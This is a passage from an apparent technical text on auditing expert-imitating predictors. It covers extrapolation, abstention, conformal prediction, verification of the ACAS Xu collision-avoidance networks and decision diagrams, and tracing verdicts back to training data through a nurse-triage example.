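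The theorem describes a limit that can be close enough to the data to matter. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) examined this limit for predictions of patients' future disease and found that class scores could reach their limiting values within a few years of the last data supplied.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, using artificial data with two inputs and two classes. All six gave fairly reliable probabilities for ordinary test cases. A Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models where the cases of each class lie, became less certain far from the training data, but none of the four neural-network methods, which included an ensemble, did so consistently. But the Gaussian process became more certain about distant points as the training set grew. In an extra experiment where both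 classes had identical distributions, only the mixture stayed uncertain far from the training data. The researchers warn against generalising beyond their three datasets.

There is also good evidence that networks can make cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied images and text from eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions usually moved towards a constant, close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the networks' built-in constants determined the output.

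The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues' theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values can't. But a breathing rate typed on a keyboard can be any number. If a colleague types 290 instead of 29 for the patient at 39.1 °C, the network that gave 67 gives 977. A range check in ordinary code would stop this, and every predictor of this kind should have one.

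The constant is not always a safe answer either. For the nine patients, the constant with the smallest squared error is their average score of 50.6, which is a little over half a point above the cutoff for "see now". If the nurse had labelled a few more people with colds, the default would have been "wait".

### Inside or outside the cases

If a predictor should abstain outside its labelled cases, it needs a definition of "outside". A common definition is anywhere beyond the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every labelled case. For the nine patients, the hull is a rectangle. *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) confines its Gaussian process to the hull of the measured points because tests showed poor predictions beyond it.

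Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this definition stops being useful when there are many inputs. If cases with d inputs are scattered evenly in a ball, it takes about 2^(d/2)/d of them before a new case is likely to fall inside their hull. That is roughly 50 cases for 20 inputs and 11 trillion for 100. They found the same pattern in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When they used ten randomly chosen features from a trained network, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. They conclude that successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time, and that being outside the hull is no sign of a bad prediction.

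Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that there are fewer features than there seem to be. He compressed the 128 values in a network's last hidden layer to eight or even four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images were inside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images do lie outside the hull of the original data, but only to a limited extent. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), both sides are probably right, because a prediction can interpolate along the low-dimensional shape that real data follow and still be outside the hull in the full space.

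Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding for an auditor is that closeness to the training cases predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Suppose an expert has labelled only the 1,024 combinations of extreme values for ten inputs, and each input's two extremes are two steps apart. A patient who is average in every respect is inside the hull but 3.2 steps from the nearest labelled case. A patient with one reading just past an extreme and the rest at their extremes is outside the hull but almost identical to a labelled case. A rule that lets the model answer only inside the hull would accept the first patient and reject the second, even though the model is more likely to be right about the second.

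Distance becomes less useful for comparing cases as the number of inputs grows. For random points in a cube, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is nearly half the average with two inputs, but only about 6% of it with 100. Every case is then almost equally far away, so the nearest one is hardly a better guide than the others unless the builder has removed irrelevant inputs or the data really vary in only a few ways.

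### Deciding when to abstain

How confident a predictor should be before it answers depends on how bad its mistakes would be. In one of their experiments, Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is more than the 0 for abstaining only when *p* is above 0.8. A hospital would set different penalties for its two kinds of error, because sending an urgent patient to the waiting room is much worse than seeing someone too soon.

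Kang and colleagues trained the network to predict these rewards directly, which made its drift towards a constant useful. With ten equally common classes, naming one without looking at the image earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so when the predictions fall back to their averages, abstaining has the highest predicted reward. The approach worked well on unfamiliar images. However, they found exceptions to the drift, including images altered to fool the network, and they can't yet say exactly when to rely on the drift.

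Other methods build the warning into the predictor. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts a Gaussian process in each leaf of a tree. Close to the leaf's own cases the prediction is their average, and further away the Gaussian process takes over and the uncertainty grows. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) uses a network to predict how single cells respond, and measures how densely the training cases fill the surrounding region of the network's features. If the network meets certain conditions, this measure provably falls to zero as inputs move away from the training cases in almost any direction. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to give low-confidence predictions on random noise, which also lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs. But a proof about what happens infinitely far away doesn't show that the warning comes soon enough for the overdose patient,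 who is only 1.1 steps from a labelled case.

Rocha and colleagues object to using distance at all. They fitted predictors to an artificial wave pattern that follows an exact formula. Once a method had recovered the formula, the training data were enough to determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries. Ensembles of networks gave confident but wrong answers to these queries, and distance-based measures ranked the same queries among the most uncertain. Abstaining by distance would therefore have sent experts questions that could be answered from the formula and the training data.

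They are right when an exact rule exists. If a nurse works out a dose by multiplying body weight by a constant, the predictor should do the same multiplication, however heavy the patient is. But when the experts can't state such a rule, distance from the labelled cases is often the best warning available.

*Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) shows that something weaker than an exact rule can be enough. Standard guarantees include a penalty for how far the new inputs have moved from the old ones, and adding cases doesn't remove it. The paper proves that, for certain very smooth functions, the error outside the training region shrinks to zero as cases accumulate, and that the smoothness determines how far out this works. Such functions are common in physics and engineering. The result doesn't cover a verdict that switches at a threshold, and nobody has shown that it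 covers a nurse's scores.

Whatever rule a predictor uses to decide when to abstain, an auditor should ask for both the share of cases it passes to people and its error rate on the rest, because a predictor that abstains on every case makes no errors. The nearest-neighbour program for the 1990 census left about 40% of its answers to clerks and was still useful.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guaranteed margin of error to any predictor. The builder holds back some labelled cases, called calibration cases, and records how far each prediction is from the expert's score. Suppose the errors for nine calibration patients are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 14 points. If the next patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so there is at least a 90% chance that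 the expert's score is within 14 points of the prediction.

For the patient at 39.1 °C, bilinear interpolation gives 66, so the interval runs from 52 to 80. Every score in that interval means "see now", so the predictor can answer. If the interval had included scores on both sides of 50, the predictor should have abstained. In general, with *n* calibration cases and an accepted failure rate α, the margin is the *k*th smallest error, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A 95% guarantee therefore requires at least 19 calibration cases.

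The guarantee requires no assumption about smoothness or how the predictor works, and the number of calibration cases doesn't grow with the number of inputs. But a bad predictor produces wide intervals, and with 59,000 empty cells in the grid, the interval may well cover most of the scale.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all patients. If 5% of patients belong to a rare group and the interval misses all of them, the guarantee still holds as long as the interval is right for 95% of the other patients. An auditor who cares about a particular group needs calibration cases from that group.

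The conformal guarantee also depends on new patients being like the calibration patients. If a network had the same nine calibration errors, its interval for the overdose patient would run from −16 to 12, entirely within "wait". One improvement is to divide each calibration error by the predictor's uncertainty estimate. Suppose the largest ratio for the Gaussian process is 2. The interval for the patient at 39.1 °C is then 71 ± 10, and the interval for the overdose patient is 34 ± 46, which includes both verdicts, so the predictor abstains. But this protection comes from the Gaussian process, since the conformal guarantee doesn't extend to patients from a different population.

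### Choosing the next case to label

Experts need to label fewer cases if the builder chooses the cases carefully. At 38.5 °C, the nurse's verdict changes from "wait" to "see now" somewhere between 25 and 35 breaths a minute. Finding the switch takes nine questions if the builder asks about every whole number in between, but at most four if the builder asks about 30 first and then halves the remaining range each time.

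Choosing which cases to label saves fewer labels when the judgement is complicated. Kearns and Ron (1998), in *Testing Problems with Sub-Learning Sample Complexity*, point out that learning a tree with *s* leaves takes on the order of *s* labels even if the learner chooses every case to be labelled. Each leaf can have its own verdict, and labelling a case in one leaf doesn't reveal the verdict in another.

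Finding out whether a reasonably small tree could fit at all takes fewer labels. Kearns and Ron's test takes pairs of nearby cases and checks how often their verdicts agree. If a small tree fits, most pairs fall in the same leaf and agree. With a fixed number of inputs, the labels required grow roughly with the square root of *s*, so a builder could in principle reject trees before collecting a full set of labels. But the test only rules out judgements that are very far from any such tree, and here too the guarantee becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. For ten inputs, one factor in the guarantee is already above 10³².

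A common strategy is to ask the expert about the case where the predictor is least certain, so the choice of predictor matters a great deal. The Gaussian process is much less certain about the overdose patient than about the one at 39.1 °C. One label for the overdose patient would show that very slow breathing is an emergency. Once the settings are fixed, the variance of the Gaussian process does not depend on the nurse's scores, so a builder can plan the questions before she answers any.

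Disagreement between the two networks is a poor guide to which patients the builder should ask the nurse about. The networks differ by 55 points on the patient with 41.5 °C and 45 breaths a minute, whose urgency nobody would doubt, but by only 22 points on the patient at 39.1 °C, where the nurse's answer would be useful. They agree exactly on the overdose patient, so a builder who relied on their disagreement would never ask about that patient, and neither would one who asked only about scores near 50.

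A strategy can only pick cases that are on the list of candidates. If the list comes from last year's records of a clinic that never sees overdoses, someone has to add the slow-breathing patient by hand, and an experienced nurse is the obvious person to ask. Builders also need to keep the chosen cases separate from the calibration and test cases. Because they chose these cases for being unusual or difficult, error rates and conformal margins based on them would not describe the clinic's usual patients.

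## One collision-avoidance table stored in four ways

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison of these methods. Researchers have stored its decision logic as a lookup table, decision trees, neural networks and binary decision diagrams. ACAS Xu is a good test of how well each method stores decisions and allows them to be checked, but not of how well it imitates people, because the labels come from optimisation rather than from experts.

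### The table

The system receives seven inputs about the aircraft that carries it and another aircraft, the intruder:

- the distance between them
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until they lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

It then gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turns to the left or right.

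Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how optimisation produces such a table. Every advisory *a* in every state *s* has a score Q(s, a), which starts at zero. The computer then repeats this update until the scores settle:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, with penalties for near collisions, alerts and reversals of direction. T is the probability that the aircraft will be in state s′ one second later, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The advisory with the highest score is the label for that state.

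Real measurements rarely match the values in the table exactly, so the system uses the entry for the nearest grid point. This is the nearest-neighbour method, as in the nurse example, but with a stored case at every grid point.

There is more than one version of the table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, worked with five tables, one for each previous advisory, and cite an aviation standard from December 2020 as their source. Each has 10 times, 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings and 12 values for each speed:

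10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) used a different table with 120 million states, counting all the previous advisories. The table took up more than 2 GB even after its makers had cut it to a 180th of its original size. Julian and colleagues wanted a version smaller than 120 MB, which would fit on older certified aircraft computers.

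### Trees and a network on the same table

Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees whose leaves held average scores. Trees of up to 100 MB gave the wrong advisory in over 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB and was wrong in 2.02%. Only the largest trees had a lower error rate.

One likely reason is that the correct turn depends on how distance, direction and speed combine, while each question in the tree concerns one input. Expert-Ease had the same difficulty with the line X = Y. But the comparison somewhat favours the network, because the researchers built the tree to reduce errors in the scores and trained the network with a loss that also helped preserve the choice of advisory.

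That loss was necessary because the two best scores in a state are often close. Suppose the table scores "weak left" at 10 and "strong left" at 9. A network that predicts 11 and 8 has the same squared error as one that predicts 9 and 10, but the second network gives the wrong advisory. An asymmetric loss penalizes errors more heavily if they could change the choice. In Julian and Kochenderfer's version, the penalty for an error of size *e* is 40(e² + |e|) if it scores another advisory too high, four times that if it scores the best advisory too low, and e² otherwise. The first network's loss is then 2 and the second's is 400.

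With ordinary squared error, a network kept 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. With the asymmetric loss, it kept 90–94%.

### Near collisions in simulation

A wrong advisory here only means one that differs from the table's. To find out whether the differences mattered, Julian and colleagues simulated encounters with noisy sensors and counted near collisions:

| Version | Near collisions per million encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn |
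|---|---|---|
| Original table | 155 | 0.7% |
| One large network | 127 | 0.7% |
| Updated table | 147 | 2.7% |
| 45 small networks | 185 | 4.8% |
| 45 networks, one penalty moved outside | 156 | 4.4% |
| 45 networks, also trained with run-time adjustments | 145 | 3.1% |

The first two rows come from 1.5 million encounters. The other four come from 10 million encounters and use a revised collision-avoidance table, so figures are comparable only within each group.

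The large network had fewer near collisions than the table it copied. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network changing smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps from one entry to the next. Goldberg's models similarly did better than the psychologists they imitated. But the large network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. The first set of small networks had 25% more near collisions than the table.

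The researchers found two causes. First, the table penalized ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass close to each other. This penalty made the scores drop abruptly at the edge of a narrow band, and the networks blurred the drop. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and calculated it afterwards with an ordinary formula. Second, the system adjusts the table's scores during flight, for example to stop strong turns from ending too early. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best score and the others, so these adjustments no longer changed the networks' choice when they should have. Training with the adjustments included largely solved this.

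The final networks had 21 fewer near collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be chance, and they still reversed more turns. The simulations showed the first set's extra near collisions, which no one would have predicted from the overall error rate or from reading that set's weights.

### The states that need a turn

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 published networks with their own tables. The networks matched the table 92% to 99% of the time in states where it gives "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time in states that need a turn.

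An average can hide this difference. If nine out of ten states were clear, the first of the five networks would agree with the table in 94% of all states, even though it is wrong in 43% of the states that need a turn. An auditor should therefore ask for the error rate in the states where an error is dangerous.

However, these networks almost certainly learned from a different version of the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had already analysed the same networks in *Reluplex* and describe the networks as an early prototype. Julian and Kochenderfer confirm that the training data was an early version of the ACAS Xu table, and the standard that Boniol and colleagues cite appeared three years after *Reluplex*. Boniol and colleagues also don't say whether they tested each network only at the vertical-separation time it was built for.

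Some of the disagreement may therefore come from changes to the table rather than the networks' mistakes. The large network achieved 90–94% on its own table, which suggests that the changes matter a good deal, although nobody has published the same figure for the small networks. Measuring how well a network copies a table requires comparing it with the table it was trained on.

### Binary decision diagrams

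Boniol and colleagues' alternative was a binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that different paths can rejoin, which can make it much smaller. To determine parity, or whether the number of signs present is odd or even, a tree needs 1,024 leaves for ten signs, while a diagram needs only 19 questions. After each sign, all that matters is whether the count so far is odd or even, so all paths with the same answer can share the rest of the diagram.

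To build a diagram for ACAS Xu, the researchers:

1. Numbered the values of each input and wrote the numbers in binary, which took 30 bits for the six inputs in each table.
2. Built a diagram for each advisory that answers "yes" for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory.
3. Merged identical parts and let a program look for a better order for the questions.
4. Checked that every state belonged to exactly one advisory.
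5. Dropped the largest of the five diagrams, because its advisory applies whenever the other four don't.

They used a Gray code, a form of binary in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in a Gray code (010 to 110). Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so a Gray code gives the program more identical parts to merge. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For the table used after a strong right turn, reordering the questions reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

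The resulting diagrams matched the tables in every state and took up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the original. Part of that reduction comes from leaving out the scores, but a list of the advisories alone, at three bits each, would still take about 34 MB. On a desktop computer, the diagram was also faster on average than both the table and the networks.

The diagrams leave out the scores, which the system needs when there are several intruders. Suppose the scores for one intruder are 9 for a left turn and 8 for a right turn, and for another they are 2 and 8. The best advisory is "left" for the first intruder and "right" for the second. Adding the scores gives 11 for left and 16 for right, so the aircraft should turn right. The diagrams would return only "left" and "right", which isn't enough information to choose between the two turns. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge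 that their diagrams can't handle several intruders. They estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

The 2018 design also uses scores to allow for imperfect sensors. It adds up the weighted scores for several likely intruder positions, which is impossible with a diagram that shows only advisories.

An exact diagram also requires a complete table. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, note that the specification for a network is usually a set of examples that doesn't cover every input. A nurse's verdicts are such a set. A diagram could reproduce all of them, but someone would still have to decide what it should return for the cells she never labelled.

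### Falling back on the table

A safety net is a list of the states where the network gives the wrong advisory, stored with the correct ones. A program builds the list after training by running the network on every state in the table. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the state isn't there. The system therefore gives the correct advisory for every state in the table, and a poor network only makes the list longer.

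Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this on two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical advisories. They trained and tested the networks on the same data, which is normally a serious mistake but was reasonable here because the table contains every state on the grid and the network only has to memorise it.

The best networks had three to five hidden layers and were right in at least 97% of states. With the exceptions included, the horizontal system was almost a thousand times smaller than its table, and the vertical one more than ten times smaller. Networks that learned only which advisory was best needed fewer exceptions than networks that learned all the scores, but this saving has the same drawback as in the diagrams.

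It is not clear how well this would work for the real system, whose full tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a network with its safety net needs at least 65 MB per table, based on earlier work that held one input fixed. If that is right, the exceptions take up far more space than the network.

Checking every grid point also leaves the spaces between grid points unchecked. Rounding each measurement to the nearest grid point before running the network extends the guarantee to those spaces, but removes the smooth behaviour that may have helped the network in simulation.

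Safety nets make corrections easy. If someone finds a wrong advisory, they can add that state to the exceptions without changing any other advisory, whereas retraining the network could change many. But the program can find the network's mistakes only because it has the right answer for every state. If the network predicted a nurse's verdicts instead, the exceptions could cover only patients she had labelled.

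### Proving a property of a network

Without a complete table, an auditor can still use Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, to prove that some networks always obey a particular rule. Testing individual inputs cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

The nurse's first hand-written network, which gave the patient at 39.1 °C a score of 67, is small enough to show how such a proof works. Suppose we want to prove that everyone with a temperature of 37 to 40 °C who takes 30 to 35 breaths a minute gets "see now". In the network's rescaled inputs, T is between −1 and 1 and B is between 0.5 and 1. To prove the rule, we check whether any patient in this range could score below 50.

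Seven hidden units affect the score. Each is either on (passing its value along) or off (giving zero), so there are 128 combinations. Once they are all fixed, the score is an ordinary weighted sum, and finding its lowest value is a standard problem called linear programming. Most combinations can't occur. Because B is at least 0.5, r(B) is always on, while r(−B) and r(−T − B − 1) are always off. Splitting the patients at 38.5 °C, where T = 0, leaves one undecided unit on each side. That makes four cases:

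| Case | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|
| T at least 0, T + B at least 1 | 72.5 |
| T at least 0, T + B at most 1 | 62.5 |
| T at most 0, B − T at most 1 | 55 |
| T at most 0, B − T at least 1 | 50 |

No score is below 50, so the rule holds for every patient in the range, including those nobody has tested. It holds only narrowly, because the network gives exactly 50 to a patient with a temperature of 37 °C and a breathing rate of 30 breaths a minute.

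Reluplex searches for a violation in much the same way, but delays splitting. It starts with values that may break the on-or-off rule for some units, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it several times. If it finds an input that breaks the property, the auditor gets a counterexample. If it exhausts the possibilities without finding one, the property holds, though Katz and colleagues acknowledge a small risk that rounding errors make the result wrong.

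Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 hidden units, which gives too many combinations of active and inactive units to check one by one. Reluplex took about eight hours to prove that 42 of the networks never give "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. Another property took 50 hours for a single network, and a third was unresolved when time ran out. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

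### Properties that fail in the table

Boniol and colleagues tested the same ten properties on their diagrams. This is much simpler, because a program can combine the diagram with the property and check whether any state breaks it. Four of the ten failed in at least one table, and the counterexamples were real entries in the tables. They conclude that several properties proved for networks don't hold in the tables.

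The details make this less surprising:

| Property | Result for the networks | Tables where it fails, by previous advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | Proved for 41, unresolved for 4 | Clear, strong left, strong right |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, false for 35 | Clear, strong left, strong right |
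| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, turn strong right | Proved for the 1 tested | Weak right, strong right |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, never turn strongly | Unresolved for the 1 tested | Weak left, weak right |

Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams don't contain, so the check on the diagrams must have used a different form of them. Property 2 was also false for nearly all the networks. Katz and colleagues proved property 5 only for a network used after "clear of conflict", and the property also holds in the table used after that advisory. It fails only in tables whose matching networks nobody had tested. Reluplex never proved property 7. The networks also came from an earlier version of the table, so none of these results shows a network obeying a rule that its own table breaks.

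Property 8 requires the system to give either "clear" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Boniol and colleagues found that the property holds in the table, but Reluplex found an input for which the network violated it. Katz and colleagues knew of the discrepancy from simulations and planned to retrain the network.

When a sensible rule fails in the table, someone has to decide which is wrong. When property 2 failed, Katz and colleagues decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable because the system is meant to favour its previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the rule should count as the truth. The same question would arise if a nurse's stated rule conflicted with her scores, as happened with the experts in the soybean study.

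### From one advisory to a safe flight

A proved property concerns only a single advisory, while a collision depends on a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the same prototype networks over complete encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from the moment of collision, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have reached that point from a safe distance.

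They usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one collision, the aircraft was already leaving the path of a faster intruder behind it when the network turned it back. Random simulations at a constant altitude difference of zero produced only about 17 collisions on average in 1.5 million runs, and missed the more extreme combinations of speeds. Bak and Tran didn't test the original table, so the fault may lie in the table, the networks or both.

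Bak and Tran also tested a version that rounds its inputs before running the network. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one without analysing its hidden units. They proved this version safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, but not over the full range of speeds, which starts at 100. The proof for 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second took about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors. An earlier proof for a simpler system, with fixed speeds and smaller networks, had taken 227 hours of processor time.

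Verification still had clear limits in 2026. Christensen and colleagues conclude in their review that it can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has used it to show that a network agrees with a complete table. They cite a comparison of tools for aircraft collision avoidance in which no tool could both settle every question and handle large networks. The closest attempt they describe is an earlier safety net that divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove the network correct throughout each one. It covered only aircraft at the same altitude, with a single speed for each aircraft.

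### Thirty questions nobody can read

The diagrams avoid most of these limits on single advisories, since a program can check any property of the table exactly. But they are too large for a person to read. Reading the diagram used after a strong right turn would take 134 hours at one node a second, and there are four other diagrams.

A patient auditor could trace a single verdict by hand, since it takes at most 30 questions to find out whether a particular advisory applies. But a pilot would learn almost nothing from the answers. A typical question is whether the second bit in the code for the distance is a 1. The order that saved so much space also jumps between inputs, starting with two bits of the distance, then two of the heading and two of the direction. Frenkel's kidney tree also consists of yes-or-no questions, but a doctor can understand each of them and never has to answer more than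 four.

People can read the properties, most of which fit in a sentence, and a pilot can judge each counterexample because it is a specific encounter. So when a predictor is too large to read, the auditor writes down the properties it must satisfy, including what it must not do, has a program check them, and decides whether each counterexample is a fault. As with stress tests, someone has to think of the right properties. None of the ten that Katz and colleagues tested would have ruled out turning back into the path of an intruder coming up from behind.

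## Tracing a verdict back to the cases behind it

Reluplex can prove that a neural network obeys a rule without any information about the cases it was trained on. Many defenders of neural networks argue that if a predictor passes demanding tests, an auditor gains little from a list of the cases behind each verdict.

Those who want the cases shown reply that nobody can dispute a precedent they can't see. And a test can show that a predictor is wrong about a kind of patient, but not which label to correct.

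### What an auditor can trace

Interpolation links a verdict to the cases behind it most directly. With the bilinear method, the score of 66 for the patient at 39.1 °C and 29 breaths a minute comes from four labelled patients with known weights, and the other five have no effect.

A decision tree gives the path to a leaf and the labelled cases in that leaf. This patient's leaf contains four patients, who scored 10, 20, 30 and 45 and could all wait. The verdict also depends on patients in other leaves, whose cases helped set the thresholds.

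Suppose the nurse gave her score of 65 to a patient with 39 °C and 25 breaths, but someone typed 40 °C by mistake. That case is in a different leaf from the patient at 39.1 °C. After the correction, CART still splits first at 30 breaths, but its temperature threshold moves from 39.25 to 38.75 °C, which changes the verdict for the patient at 39.1 °C from "wait" to "see now". An auditor who had checked only the four cases in that patient's original leaf, all of them correct, would have missed the error.

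In a neural network, each training step adjusts the weights to fit many cases at once, and later steps build on earlier ones, so no weight corresponds to a particular patient.

### When a label turns out to be wrong

Suppose the nurse wrote 80 for the patient with 38.5 °C and 35 breaths but meant 60. The verdict is "see now" either way.

With bilinear interpolation, this case has a weight of 0.24 in the score of the patient at 39.1 °C, so that score falls by 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 points, to 61. A patient with 38.5 °C and 27 breaths falls from 52 to 48 and should have waited. If the clinic stored the weights with each verdict, it can find every patient whose verdict changes. A score in which the bad case has a weight of *w* falls by 20*w* points, so the clinic only needs to review patients who scored from 50 to just under 50 + 20*w*.

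The tree doesn't change, because CART used the nurse's verdicts, not her scores. But a correction that crosses the cutoff can change every question in the tree, as the earlier one from 45 to 55 did. After such a correction, the clinic has to rebuild the tree and compare the old and new verdicts on past patients.

The same procedure works for a network, but the comparison is harder to interpret. The two hand-written networks fit identical labels and still differ by 22 points on the patient at 39.1 °C. If a retrained network gives a new verdict, the cause may be the corrected label or a different random start. The clinic should keep the starting weights and the order of the cases fixed, or train several networks with each set of labels and compare the averages.

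### Influence functions

Retraining once for every case is slow when there are many cases. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. It answers the question of how a prediction would change if a particular case had not been in the training set. For a prediction f(x) and *n* training cases, the estimate for removing case *i* is

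change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

- ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on case *i*, which shows how strongly that case pulls on each weight.
- H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average loss. Its inverse allows for how much the other cases resist a change in the weights.
- ∇f(x) shows how the prediction responds to each weight.

A simple weighted sum shows how well this works, because the exact answer is easy to calculate. In the rescaled units for temperature (T) and breathing (B), the best fit to the nurse's nine scores is 50.6 + 15T + 29.2B, which gives the patient at 39.1 °C a score of 68. This score is also a weighted sum of the nurse's nine labels. For four of the labelled patients, the figures are:

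| Labelled patient (score) | Weight of the label | Estimated change if removed | Actual change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C, 35 breaths (95) | 0.24 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| 38.5 °C, 25 breaths (45) | 0.11 | +0.62 | +0.69 |
| 37 °C, 35 breaths (70) | 0.11 | −0.59 | −1.06 |
| 37 °C, 15 breaths (10) | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.14 |

Removing the patient whose label has the largest weight barely changes the prediction, because the score predicted for that patient from the other eight is 94.5, close to the nurse's label of 95. But if the nurse had meant 85, correcting the label would lower the prediction by 2.4 points. An auditor has to decide whether to look at the effect of changing a label or the effect of removing a case, and Koh and Liang's method can estimate both.

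The estimates in the table are too small because the formula calculates the effect of a tiny change in a case's importance and assumes the effect grows in proportion up to complete removal. Removing one of only nine cases is a big change, but with thousands of cases the error for a model this simple is usually negligible. Koh and Liang found that such estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

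They also showed why influence differs from similarity. In one example, a training image of a 7 lowered the classifier's confidence on another 7 because the model represented the two very differently. A search for similar images would not have found this effect.

The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. A neural network's loss usually has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, with large differences between test cases.

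The Hessian also becomes very large for big networks. It has 1,089 entries for the eight-unit network with 33 parameters, but it would have 360 billion for the large collision-avoidance network, which has about 600,000 parameters. Practical methods therefore approximate the Hessian or leave it out. GradSim leaves it out and compares the gradients of the two cases, while K-FAC approximates it using smaller matrices for each layer.

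Even a perfect calculation of the effect of removing each case on its own would miss some of what an auditor wants to know. If two nurses mislabelled nearly identical patients, removing either case alone may not change the verdict, even though removing both would.

### What attribution could do by 2026

Training-data attribution is the wider problem of tracing a model's output back to the data it was trained on. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes this more tractable by considering one specific network, with its starting weights and the order of its training data fixed. The method works backwards through the saved training steps to calculate how the final output depends on how much each case counts in training. It predicts the effect of removing a group of cases by adding up their separate effects.

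They tested this by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. These are the best results available for tracing a network's output to its training data, and they show that training doesn't erase the link between the two.

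However, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network, and it has to be repeated for every verdict. Tracing one test image took about 15 minutes, so tracing a thousand would take about 250 hours. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the effects for many test cases together. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and it needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard procedures don't do. Removing a random 1% of the data is also an easier test than removing every label from one careless nurse, whose mistakes may all be in the same direction.

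Checking a method that estimates the influence of individual training cases requires a lot of retraining. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 text sequences, one at a time, from a set of 1,024. Averaging over 50 random starts took 2,550 training runs. That much retraining is feasible for a small network trained on a few hundred expert verdicts, so an auditor could retrain without each suspicious case instead of estimating its influence.

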